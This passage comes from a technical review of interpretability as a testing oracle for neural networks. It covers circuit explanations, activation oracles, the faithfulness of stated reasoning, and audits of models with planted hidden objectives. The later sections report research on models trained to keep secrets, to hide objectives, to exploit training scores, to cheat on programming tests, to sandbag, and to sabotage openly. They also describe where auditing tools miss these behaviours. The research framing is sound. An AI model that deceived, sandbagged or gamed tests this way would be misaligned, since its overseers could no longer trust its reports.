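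The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one matching between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one circuit explanation. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

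These are toy networks, but newer work finds the same problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

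The choice of experiment also affects which circuit a researcher finds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes testing a component either by disrupting it in a normal run or by restoring it in a disrupted run. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, disrupting one changes nothing, so only restoration reveals them. If the answer needs both components, restoring one doesn't help, so only disruption reveals them.

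The circuit found also depends on other reasonable analysis choices. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the example inputs with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a method with stability guarantees. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices. The resulting circuits differed in both components and function, so they were not just different descriptions of the same mechanism.

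Méloux and colleagues point out that having many explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. An engineer who knows that a swap at some place in the network reliably changes the answer can use that fact whichever algorithm the network follows. But a tester who certifies that the network follows one particular algorithm is making a stronger claim, and the test result doesn't support that claim over a rival algorithm that passes the same test. Data can similarly fit more than one causal model of the world.

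### Restricting the map

The obvious response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. A rotation can't look up an input and calculate S from it. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) add in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that later parts of a network can plausibly use information more easily when it is in a linear form. They knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to hold an algorithm's variable in a non-linear form.

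Small recurrent networks hold some variables in nonlinear forms, so a tester who allows only linear maps could wrongly conclude that a network doesn't follow the algorithm. Allowing more complicated maps reduces this risk but makes false matches more likely. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose between the two risks.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that makes a verb singular after "man" and plural after "woman". No competent language model follows this algorithm, but a linear map may still match a model to it if the model has one direction in its internal state that distinguishes men from women and another that controls the verb.

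A simplified version shows how a linear map can connect gender with verb number. Let g be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and suppose nothing later in the network uses g. The verb depends only on n, and is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. In both sentences, n is −1. An alignment map can represent this state as g and n − g, which are −1 and 0 for the man. If a researcher inserts the woman's g and keeps n − g at 0, n becomes +1 and the verb turns plural. The swap makes the network appear to use gender to choose the verb, but the map created the connection.

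This mistake is harder to spot when the algorithm is plausible. People who add 27 and 64 carry a one from the last digits, and a language model might do the same. A researcher can test for this by swapping in the "no carry" state from 18 + 11, which should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers using rotations had not found a carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B. Sutter and colleagues (2026) allowed slightly more flexible linear maps, and the swaps worked.

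They then removed the two dimensions they had found with the map. The model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% both before the removal and when two random dimensions were removed instead. So the model hardly needs these dimensions for addition, although a researcher can use them to change the answer. This is strong evidence that the dimensions don't hold a genuine carry variable, but it is not proof, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part.

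The researchers also plotted how the output changes across the two dimensions. For a genuine variable, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, the direction that separates the inputs lines up with the direction that changes the output, but for the carry variable the two were perpendicular. Pure rotations were much less successful at producing false matches in these experiments, though the researchers proved that they can under stricter conditions.

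### New inputs and new interventions

A map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues (2025) tested a non-linear map on sentences with names absent from its training data and found low accuracy. Their other maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names. A test for memorisation therefore needs inputs that differ from the training inputs in some way that shouldn't matter to the algorithm.

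Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that even an unrestricted map gives real control over a network, and they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they make generalization the main requirement for a good explanation, because people usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in situations they haven't observed. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by a general algorithm should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. They cite a study of language models in which variables found with linear maps helped predict performance on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

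A tester can also hold back some of the interventions when training the map. For the adding network, the tester could train the map only on swaps of S alone or c alone, then test it by inserting S from a run on (4, 5, 6) and c from a run on (7, 8, 9) into a run on (1, 2, 3). The algorithm predicts 9 + 9 = 18. A map that had only learned to give the right answers for single swaps might fail this test.

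An untrained copy of the network is a useful control. If the same kind of map matches it equally well, the match is no evidence about what the trained network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to social emotions. The paper reports that many methods for explaining networks, including some causal ones, likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

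### Networks with known internals

To find out how often these methods are right, researchers need networks whose algorithm they already know. Such a network serves the same purpose as a planted fault in a test of attribution maps. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses a small network whose weights were set by hand to follow a chosen algorithm. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Its developers compare interpretability research without such test cases to inventing a microscope without pointing it at a familiar object. They also expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way.

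Compiled weights may not resemble trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) trains 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. ACDC, an automatic circuit-search method, identified these circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing, an older method. It did about as well as a faster method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients. Each network has only one simple circuit, so success is weak evidence that a method would work on a language model. The developers argue that failure is more informative, because a method that fails on such easy cases will not be faithful on large models.

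*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark that includes one network with a known circuit for the task with names. Each method ranks the network's connections by importance, and its AUC is the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it. The best gradient-based method reached 0.81. A method that measures each connection's effect exactly, by swapping it, reached only 0.28, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that it did poorly partly because it was so slow that they could run it on only a few examples. It also tests connections one at a time, which can miss their joint effects.

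The same exact method had the best score on the same task for GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-2's true circuit for this task is unknown, so the score measures how closely the circuits a method finds reproduce the model's behaviour. The two results don't contradict each other, because the networks and the measures differ. But they show that a good score for reproducing one network's behaviour doesn't guarantee that a method can identify the right connections in another.

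### Variables in language models

MIB also tests whether methods can find particular variables in language models. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy, in per cent, for Llama-3.1 8B. Each cell gives the average over layers, then the accuracy at the best layer. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activity into many separate features.

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole internal state |
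|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the chosen answer, science quiz | 88, 99 | 85, 100 | 74, 94 | 68, 100 |
| Position of the chosen answer, science quiz | 74, 84 | 69, 82 | 55, 67 | 47, 72 |
| Continent of a city | 75, 83 | 68, 80 | 64, 72 | 53, 62 |
| Carried one in addition | 54, 65 | 47, 58 | 38, 55 | 35, 45 |

DAS had the best average in every row, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that builds its features from the algorithm's predictions. The autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. Every method did poorly on the carried 1, and for a second model, Gemma-2 2B, the results on it were at chance level. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent this variable, or may represent it non-linearly.

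We can't tell from these scores whether a method has found the model's real algorithm, because nobody knows what that algorithm is. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components substantially improved the scores for finding variables in a competition based on the benchmark. These methods may have found variables that linear methods had missed. But non-linear maps can also match algorithms that a network doesn't follow, and *Parasite Features* shows that a better score on the variable for the carried 1 can come from a false match.

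The benchmark has another limitation for software testers. In the tests for variables, Mueller and colleagues left out every example the model had answered wrongly. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the methods could explain a wrong answer, which is often what a tester wants to know.

### Compact proofs

An explanation can also help prove how accurate a network is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studied small transformers that output the largest number in a list. The simplest proof of accuracy is to run the network on every list and count the right answers. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) runs, and each additional number in the list multiplies the total by 64.

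Understanding how the network works can shorten the proof. If the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies that number, the researchers don't need to test every list. They can use the weights to calculate how much a smaller number could interfere in the worst case, then count the lists for which that much interference would not change the answer.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form of the method. Researchers turn the explanation into a verifier, a program V(θ, E) that takes the network's weights θ and the explanation E and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. If V returns 90%, the network is right on at least 90% of inputs. A good explanation gives a bound close to the true accuracy with little computation.

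With this method, a wrong explanation leads to a weak bound rather than a false guarantee. If the network doesn't attend to the largest number, the worst-case calculation includes large effects from the other numbers, and the bound falls. Interchange interventions lack this protection, because a map can make a wrong explanation pass.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. But they studied only one-layer transformers that lacked several standard components, on a toy task. They could not shorten the proof much for the part of the network that determines what it copies. They also learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs.

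The main obstacle to scaling these proofs to larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation leaves out many small irregularities in the weights. In practice these may mostly cancel out, but researchers have to assume in a proof that they all push towards the wrong answer, so the bound gets worse as they accumulate. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could replace worst-case proofs with estimates for typical cases, which might work for larger networks but would give up the guarantee.

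### Following the algorithm and getting the answer right

A network can follow an algorithm perfectly and still give wrong answers if the algorithm itself is wrong. *MIB* describes an addition algorithm that carries a 1 if the last digits add up to more than 10, when it should be 10 or more. This is probably a slip in the text, but taken literally, the algorithm gives 15 + 25 = 30. A network that followed it exactly would have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% but would give the wrong answer whenever the last digits add up to 10.

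A network can also produce correct outputs without following the known algorithm. For example, a network that adds three numbers by computing b + c first and then adding a is always right, but it fails a test for an algorithm that starts with a + b. Whether this is a fault depends on the requirement. Someone who needs only correct sums should ignore the failure, but someone who has checked a particular algorithm for safety and wants to rely on that check for untested inputs has a reason to require that the network follow it.

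A tester therefore has to check separately whether the network follows the algorithm and whether the algorithm is right for the task. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing provide evidence about the first question. The second requires another source, such as the rules of arithmetic. A compact proof addresses the accuracy of the network's answers directly, but only because the researchers can state the correct answer, which is the largest number in the list.

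In the experiment on sentence pairs, evidence that the network followed the logical algorithm was also evidence that it followed a correct one, because the algorithm had produced the labels. In the pneumonia project, swapping internal states might have confirmed that the neural network followed the asthma rule, but it would not have shown that the rule was wrong for deciding whom to admit.

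## Explanations in words from language models and activation readers

Interchange interventions require a candidate algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what language models do. Asking for an explanation in words is easier. The model under test can explain its own answer, or a separate language model can explain what another system did. Researchers have also trained language models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about another network's internal activity.

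An activation oracle answers questions about a model but doesn't determine whether the model's behaviour is acceptable, so despite its name it is not by itself a test oracle. For example, it might correctly report that a model is hiding the word "tree" from a user. The model should do that if they are playing a guessing game, but hiding a patient's penicillin allergy from a doctor would be a serious fault.

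### Testing stated reasoning with a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours one option. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes how they then keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. If 200 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 140 of those cases, the faithfulness rate is 140/200, or 70%.

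Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, collected about 200 prompts on which Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight language model, reliably changed its answer when they added the user's preference. In the examples they studied, adding the preference switched the model's answer from A to B. The model's written arguments for B never mentioned the user, so a reader could not tell from them what had changed the answer.

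The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how the reasoning is graded. In *Lie to Me* (2026), reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the answers it influenced when a language model graded them, and in 82.6% when the grader was a pipeline that relied partly on keyword matching. For sycophancy hints, which tell the model what the user believes, the two graders differed by 43 percentage points. Keywords can mislead because, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out, a model may mention a hint while checking its final answer even if the hint played no part in the reasoning.

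*Lie to Me* also found that models acknowledged hints more often in their thinking, the separate text they write before answering, than in the answer itself. A tester who reads only the answers would miss some of these acknowledgments. The researchers measured this gap using keywords alone, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

*Lie to Me* counts its results as further evidence that stated reasoning is systematically unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine option B first, where it finds an argument that determines its answer. The reasoning then leaves out why the model looked at B, but the steps it gives are correct, so the omission shows only that the reasoning is incomplete, not that it is false.

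A high score is also limited evidence, because it covers only the influences that researchers thought of planting. And when a model's explanation does show that its answer followed the user's opinion, someone still has to decide whether it should have, as it probably should on a question of taste.

### Grading explanations with a model checker

Developers also use language models to explain the decisions of other systems, such as a neural network that steers a robot. The correct explanation is usually unknown, so *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests explainers in small environments where a program can calculate the relevant facts exactly. Each environment is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action.

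A program called a model checker then computes V(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s that any strategy can achieve. It also computes the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. These numbers are the test oracle. The researchers use ten types of question, such as which action is best or which of two states is safer, because any explanation of a decision relies on facts like these.

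One of their example prompts describes a 5 × 5 grid with an exit at (4,4) and a trap at (2,3), and asks the language model to rank the four moves from position (1,3). Suppose that the first number is the row, counted from 0 at the top, and that the agent moves as intended 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. Suppose also that the agent stays where it is if it hits a wall, that the trap ends the run, and that there is no time limit. A careful agent can then always reach the exit from any square except the trap, so V is 0 for the trap and 1 everywhere else.

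| Move from (1,3) | Chance of landing in the trap | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 1.0 |
| Left | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Down | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The correct ranking is up, then left and right in either order, then down. A language model might give the plausible but wrong explanation that right is the best move because the exit is down and to the right. Moving right risks a slip into the trap, unlike moving up.

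Gross and Spieker tested three open-weight models in seven environments, choosing the states they expected to be hardest. Qwen3.5, a reasoning model, passed 85% of the tests on average and Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, while random answers passed 51%. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, passed 43%.

That last result is fragile. In four environments, every score for picking the safer or the more promising of two states is exactly 0 or 1, which suggests that each comes from a single question. Without those scores, the small model would average about 50% and random answers about 47%. On randomly chosen states, the small model scored 55% and random answers 54%. There is no good evidence that the small model does worse than guessing, though it evidently does little better.

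Gross and Spieker suggest that the results are a guide to how far to trust the same language models where no formal model exists. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because an average over seven environments is weak evidence of how a model will do in another. Qwen3.5 passed 99% of the tests on a river-crossing puzzle but only 59% on a job-scheduling task, where random answers passed 53%. All seven environments are also small enough to check exactly, and Gross and Spieker warn that rewording the descriptions can change the scores.

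Passing is also necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. A language model may correctly identify up as the safest move and still give the wrong reason why a particular agent moved right. The researchers tested language models on optimal behaviour, but they point out that a model checker could analyse a specific agent's strategy in the same way.

### How activation oracles work

An activation oracle is meant to reveal what a model knows but doesn't write. Activations are the lists of numbers, or vectors, that a network computes at each layer while it processes a text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made a copy of the model they wanted to inspect, the target model, and trained the copy to answer questions about such vectors. A query has four steps:

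1. The researcher runs the target model on a prompt and records its activations at one layer.
2. The researcher writes a question for the activation oracle, with a placeholder for each recorded vector.
3. As the activation oracle processes the question, a program adds each vector to its internal state at the matching placeholder.
4. The activation oracle writes an answer in ordinary language.

The addition in the third step follows the formula

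h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here v is the recorded vector, h is the activation oracle's state at the placeholder, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction, so the activation oracle never receives an input far larger or smaller than its own states.

The training data contain about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about instructions the target model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the activation oracle has to predict up to 20 word fragments that came just before or after the ones whose activations were recorded. Training takes only about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters.

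Karvonen and colleagues then tried their activation oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one task, each of 20 models gives hints about a word without saying it. The activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that examines a model's internals. In another task, where the models follow hidden instructions without revealing them, the figures were 59% and 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, activation oracles also matched or beat the best methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

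A further test used six models trained to give bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports. An automated investigator received the activation oracle's descriptions of how training had changed each model's activations. The investigator scored 2 out of 5 on average, about the same as with an earlier internal technique. A score of 2 meant identifying the topic, such as risky finance, while a higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved normally on other topics, so the researchers were unsure whether a higher score was possible.

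### Vague, invented and second-hand answers

Jakkli and colleagues tried the published activation oracles on tasks closer to real safety work and struggled to get much use out of them. When they asked the oracles what a model was thinking at various points in its reasoning, 49.4% of the answers were generic. An answer such as "the model is uncertain about its calculations" fits most maths problems, so a tester can rarely show that it is false. Other answers were specific but invented. When a model was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was missing the number of fish caught on the first day.

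Even a correct answer from an activation oracle may not come from the model's hidden state. Around 600,000 of the oracle's training examples involve predicting nearby text, so it can reconstruct the words around a recorded activation and answer from those, which researchers call text inversion. In that case, a tester could learn as much by reading the text. The oracle can also draw on its own knowledge. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Chinese models censor, its answers without activations were as good as or better than its answers with them.

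One of their experiments was designed to rule out text inversion. They gave a model 25 problems, each in a complete version and a version that lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They then inserted 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning about the complete problems into its reasoning about the incomplete ones. The phrases were identical, so only the model's internal state differed. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the activation oracle gave the same verdict in both versions on whether information was missing. It also wrongly reported missing information for 59% of the phrases from the complete problems.

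The evidence on sycophancy is less clear. In a test by Jakkli and colleagues, the activation oracle separated reasoning from prompts with and without the user's preference with an AUC of only about 0.55 to 0.60, based on 20 pieces of reasoning. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), an activation oracle trained by the same method did much better on a similar task, with an AUC of 0.83. Its accuracy was 50% because it answered "no" to almost everything, but it gave "yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases.

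Bauer and colleagues conclude that the earlier result was largely an artefact of the activation oracle's threshold between yes and no. This would explain a low accuracy, but not necessarily a low AUC, unless Jakkli and colleagues calculated the AUC from the yes-or-no answers. With only 20 cases, chance could also account for part of the difference.

Bauer and colleagues also trained a better activation oracle. The most effective change was to replace the questions about instructions with questions about what the model would write later in its reasoning, chosen so that the preceding text didn't reveal the answer. On their own benchmark, where guessing scores 0, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Answers became less vague and included fewer made-up details, but the researchers say the new version still hallucinates frequently. They add that a tester can often learn as much by reading the model's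 written reasoning.

### Knowing when an answer is right

An activation oracle that is often wrong could still be useful if its confidence showed which answers to trust. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared several measures of confidence on the secret-word task. Text inversion can't help with this task because the word never appears in the text, and guesses made without the activations would be right at most one time in twenty.

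The simplest measure is to ask the activation oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another is to ask the original question twenty times, with some randomness, and count how often the most common answer comes up. In the forced-choice method, the researchers list the 20 possible words and calculate the probability the activation oracle assigns to each. The AUC in the table is the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one.

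| Activation oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, agreement of 20 answers | AUC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Gemma-2-9B gave its confidence as "100" practically every time, and Qwen3.6-27B was more confident on average when it was wrong. Forced choice works much better than free answers, partly because free answers often consist of a generic word such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, forced choice still produced the right word, so the activations contained more information than the free answers showed.

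But forced choice requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective doesn't have. The auditor has to rely on agreement between repeated answers instead, which loses many correct answers. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, up from 46.6% for single answers. However, they kept only 19.4% of the cases. Out of 100 cases, the filter leaves about 18 correct answers, compared with about 47 from single answers.

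### Readers with a blind spot

Researchers usually train activation oracles on a model that doesn't yet have the secret or fault the oracles will later be used to detect. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training on the suspect model itself gave worse results, although the oracle might be expected to benefit from familiarity with that model. They trained models to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained an activation oracle on each model.

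In the clearest comparison, an activation oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the activation oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, which were harder for every activation oracle to read.

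The activation oracle failed to report the word, but a probe could still find it in the oracle's internal states. Undoing the oracle training in some of the middle layers made the oracle more likely to output the word.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues report the same effect with different behaviours. An activation oracle trained on a model with a fondness for Italian food rarely detected this fondness in related models, although it did detect a fixation on submarines. They suggest this happens because the oracle learns to ignore a concept that is present in every training example and never affects the right answer.

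The tester therefore needs an earlier version of the model without the fault. That version may exist if developers introduced the fault in a distinct stage of training. If the fault emerged gradually, or during the model's initial training on large amounts of text, there may be no clean version to start from. Both studies used small models and deliberately planted behaviours, so it isn't known how strong the blind spot would be for a fault that is only partly present.

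### Audits of models with planted objectives

Tests with secret words show whether a tool can answer a question the tester already knows to ask. A harder test is to give investigators a model and ask them what is wrong with it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective based on exploiting the scoring system used in training. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams found the objective without being told what it was.

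People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave the same model to an automated investigator, a language model that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the investigator, so the figures may not carry over to other models.

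AuditBench is a broader test that uses 56 versions of one language model. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations. Further training has made each version less likely to disclose its behaviour. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

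| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given start of an answer, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

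The three best tools all rely on questioning. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat, because the investigator rarely used them or used them badly.

Internal tools beat plain chat on some target models but not others, depending on how the researchers had trained them. On the easiest group of models to audit, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the internal tools did slightly worse than chat. Activation oracles were among the best internal tools and beat chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. One model had a planted scepticism about laws regulating AI. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with the best questioning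 tools.

A tool can also produce the right clue without leading the investigator to the right conclusion. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, how a tool is set up for the investigator matters as much as the underlying technique, though this may change as investigators become more capable. The low scores may therefore partly reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model for its time.

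AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses carry no penalty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models. Its auditors had to find out which of five models were sandbagging, meaning deliberately performing below their ability on a test. After 160 hours of work, they had judged only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and flagging all three sound ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Probes of the models' internal states gave better evidence than questioning, but also raised false alarms.

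Auditors do better when a model's misbehavior is overt. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated investigator identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly. The audit flagged neither of the two sound models, but two is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since an audit that wrongly flagged 30% of sound models would still clear both about half the time.

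## What makes an oracle adequate

An audit's success rate depends on both the prompts the auditors tried and the tool that showed them the model's workings. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) argues that engineers can't judge tests and oracles separately in ordinary software either, because changing one can reverse a verdict about the other.

### What the oracle can see

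In the notation of Staats and colleagues, o(t, p) is true if program p passes test t according to oracle o. The oracle data are the part of the program's state that the oracle checks. An oracle may check only the outputs, or it may also check internal variables.

Their main example is a program that should repeat each number it receives one step later. At each step, it should output the number in its memory, then read a new number and store it, but a fault makes it store double that number. The first output is the initial 0, which is correct, so the fault can't show until the second step. The inputs are whole numbers from −49 to 50, and an input of 0 hides the fault because doubling doesn't change it. The table gives the chance of catching the fault.

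| Tests | Oracle sees the output | Oracle also sees the memory |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 one-step tests | 0% | 100% |
| One random two-step test | 99% | 99.99% |

With the output-only oracle, a single two-step test is much better than all the one-step tests combined, but with the other oracle it is slightly worse.

This example makes the best case for including interpretability in an oracle. An X-ray classifier that relies on a hospital tag resembles the program after one step. Its diagnoses are correct on images from the same hospitals, so an oracle that checks only the diagnoses would pass it. An oracle that could detect the classifier's use of the tag would fail it on the same images.

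A tester can also improve the tests. Removing the tag makes the fault affect the diagnosis, so an output-only oracle can catch it. Staats and colleagues point out that checking internal state helps an oracle less when the tests are long enough for errors to reach the output. Looking inside a model should therefore help most when nobody knows which input would expose the fault.

Seeing more does not always make an oracle better. Staats and colleagues call o₁ at least as powerful as o₂ on a set of tests TS if

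o₁(t, p) ⇒ o₂(t, p) for every t in TS

This means that o₁ fails the program on every test on which o₂ fails it. An oracle that observes more is at least as powerful on any set of tests, provided that neither oracle raises false alarms. That condition is hard to meet for a neural network, because hardly any network has a specification of its internal values, whereas the specification in the example determines what the memory should contain. An oracle written for one algorithm would fail a network that uses a different correct algorithm. The oracle in the example also reads the memory directly, while an attribution method or an activation oracle may be wrong about what is inside the network.

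The benefit also depends on where the fault is. If the program stored the right number and doubled it only on output, its outputs would be the same as before, but seeing the memory would no longer help. An oracle's power depends on the tests too; for example, an attribution map can highlight a tag only in a picture that contains one.

Staats and colleagues propose adequacy criteria that apply to the program, specification, tests and oracle together. A team can meet such a criterion with a strong oracle and a few simple tests, or with a weak oracle and tests that make faults reach the output.

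### Measuring an oracle with planted faults

Mutation testing can measure such a combination. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as > in place of ≥. A test kills a mutant if the oracle judges that the mutant fails that test. A test set TS and an oracle o are together adequate for a set of mutants M if, for every mutant m in M, o(t, m) is false for some test t in TS. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

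*Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (Hossain and Dwyer, 2022) explains why simpler measures are not enough. A test catches a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the code produces a wrong internal state, the error reaches the output, and the oracle recognises the output as wrong. Code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, covers only the first condition, so a test suite without any oracle can reach 100%. Newer measures count a piece of code only if it influences a value that the oracle checks, but the check may be too loose to notice a fault. Of the measures the paper compares, only mutation testing requires the oracle to detect faults.

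Mutation testing takes a lot of computation because the whole test suite has to run on every mutant. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, so no oracle can catch them, and these mutants are hard to identify.

Researchers who plant shortcuts in neural networks face the same two problems as those who use mutation testing. Making a mutant of a network usually requires a new training run, so experiments tend to use dozens of faulty networks at most. A network may also ignore the shortcut in its training pictures, just as a mutant may behave like the original. Adebayo and colleagues screened out such networks by checking how they responded to an added tag.

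### Searching for an oracle's mistakes

A mutation score measures missed faults but not false alarms. *OASIs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that searches for examples of both. It works on assertions, conditions inside a Java program that should hold whenever the program behaves correctly.

OASIs finds false alarms by searching for an input that violates the assertion in the unmodified program. In one example, a method computes x − y, and its assertion requires the result to differ from x. The tool finds the input x = 1057 and y = 0. The correct result is then x, so the assertion is wrong.

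To find a missed fault, OASIs looks for a mutant and a test for which some variable has the wrong value but the assertion still passes. In one example, a method returns the larger of a and b, and its assertion requires the result to be at least as large as each of them. One mutant returns −a where it should return a. For a = −1 and b = −110, it returns 1, which satisfies the assertion. The developer can fix the assertion by also requiring the result to equal a or b.

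A developer still has to know what the program is meant to do. When an assertion fails on the unmodified program, either the assertion or the program may be wrong. If the program is wrong and the developer changes the assertion to match it, the oracle will no longer detect the fault.

Developers are not good at finding these mistakes without help. In *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2019), 39 participants judged whether assertions raised a false alarm, missed a fault or did neither. They were right 29% of the time, about what random guessing among three answers would give. Another 29 participants tried to improve faulty assertions. Those who used the OASIs tool got 33% of the assertions fully correct, and those without it got 21%. When one of the tool's own developers used it, the average mutation score rose from 50.1% to 98.4%.

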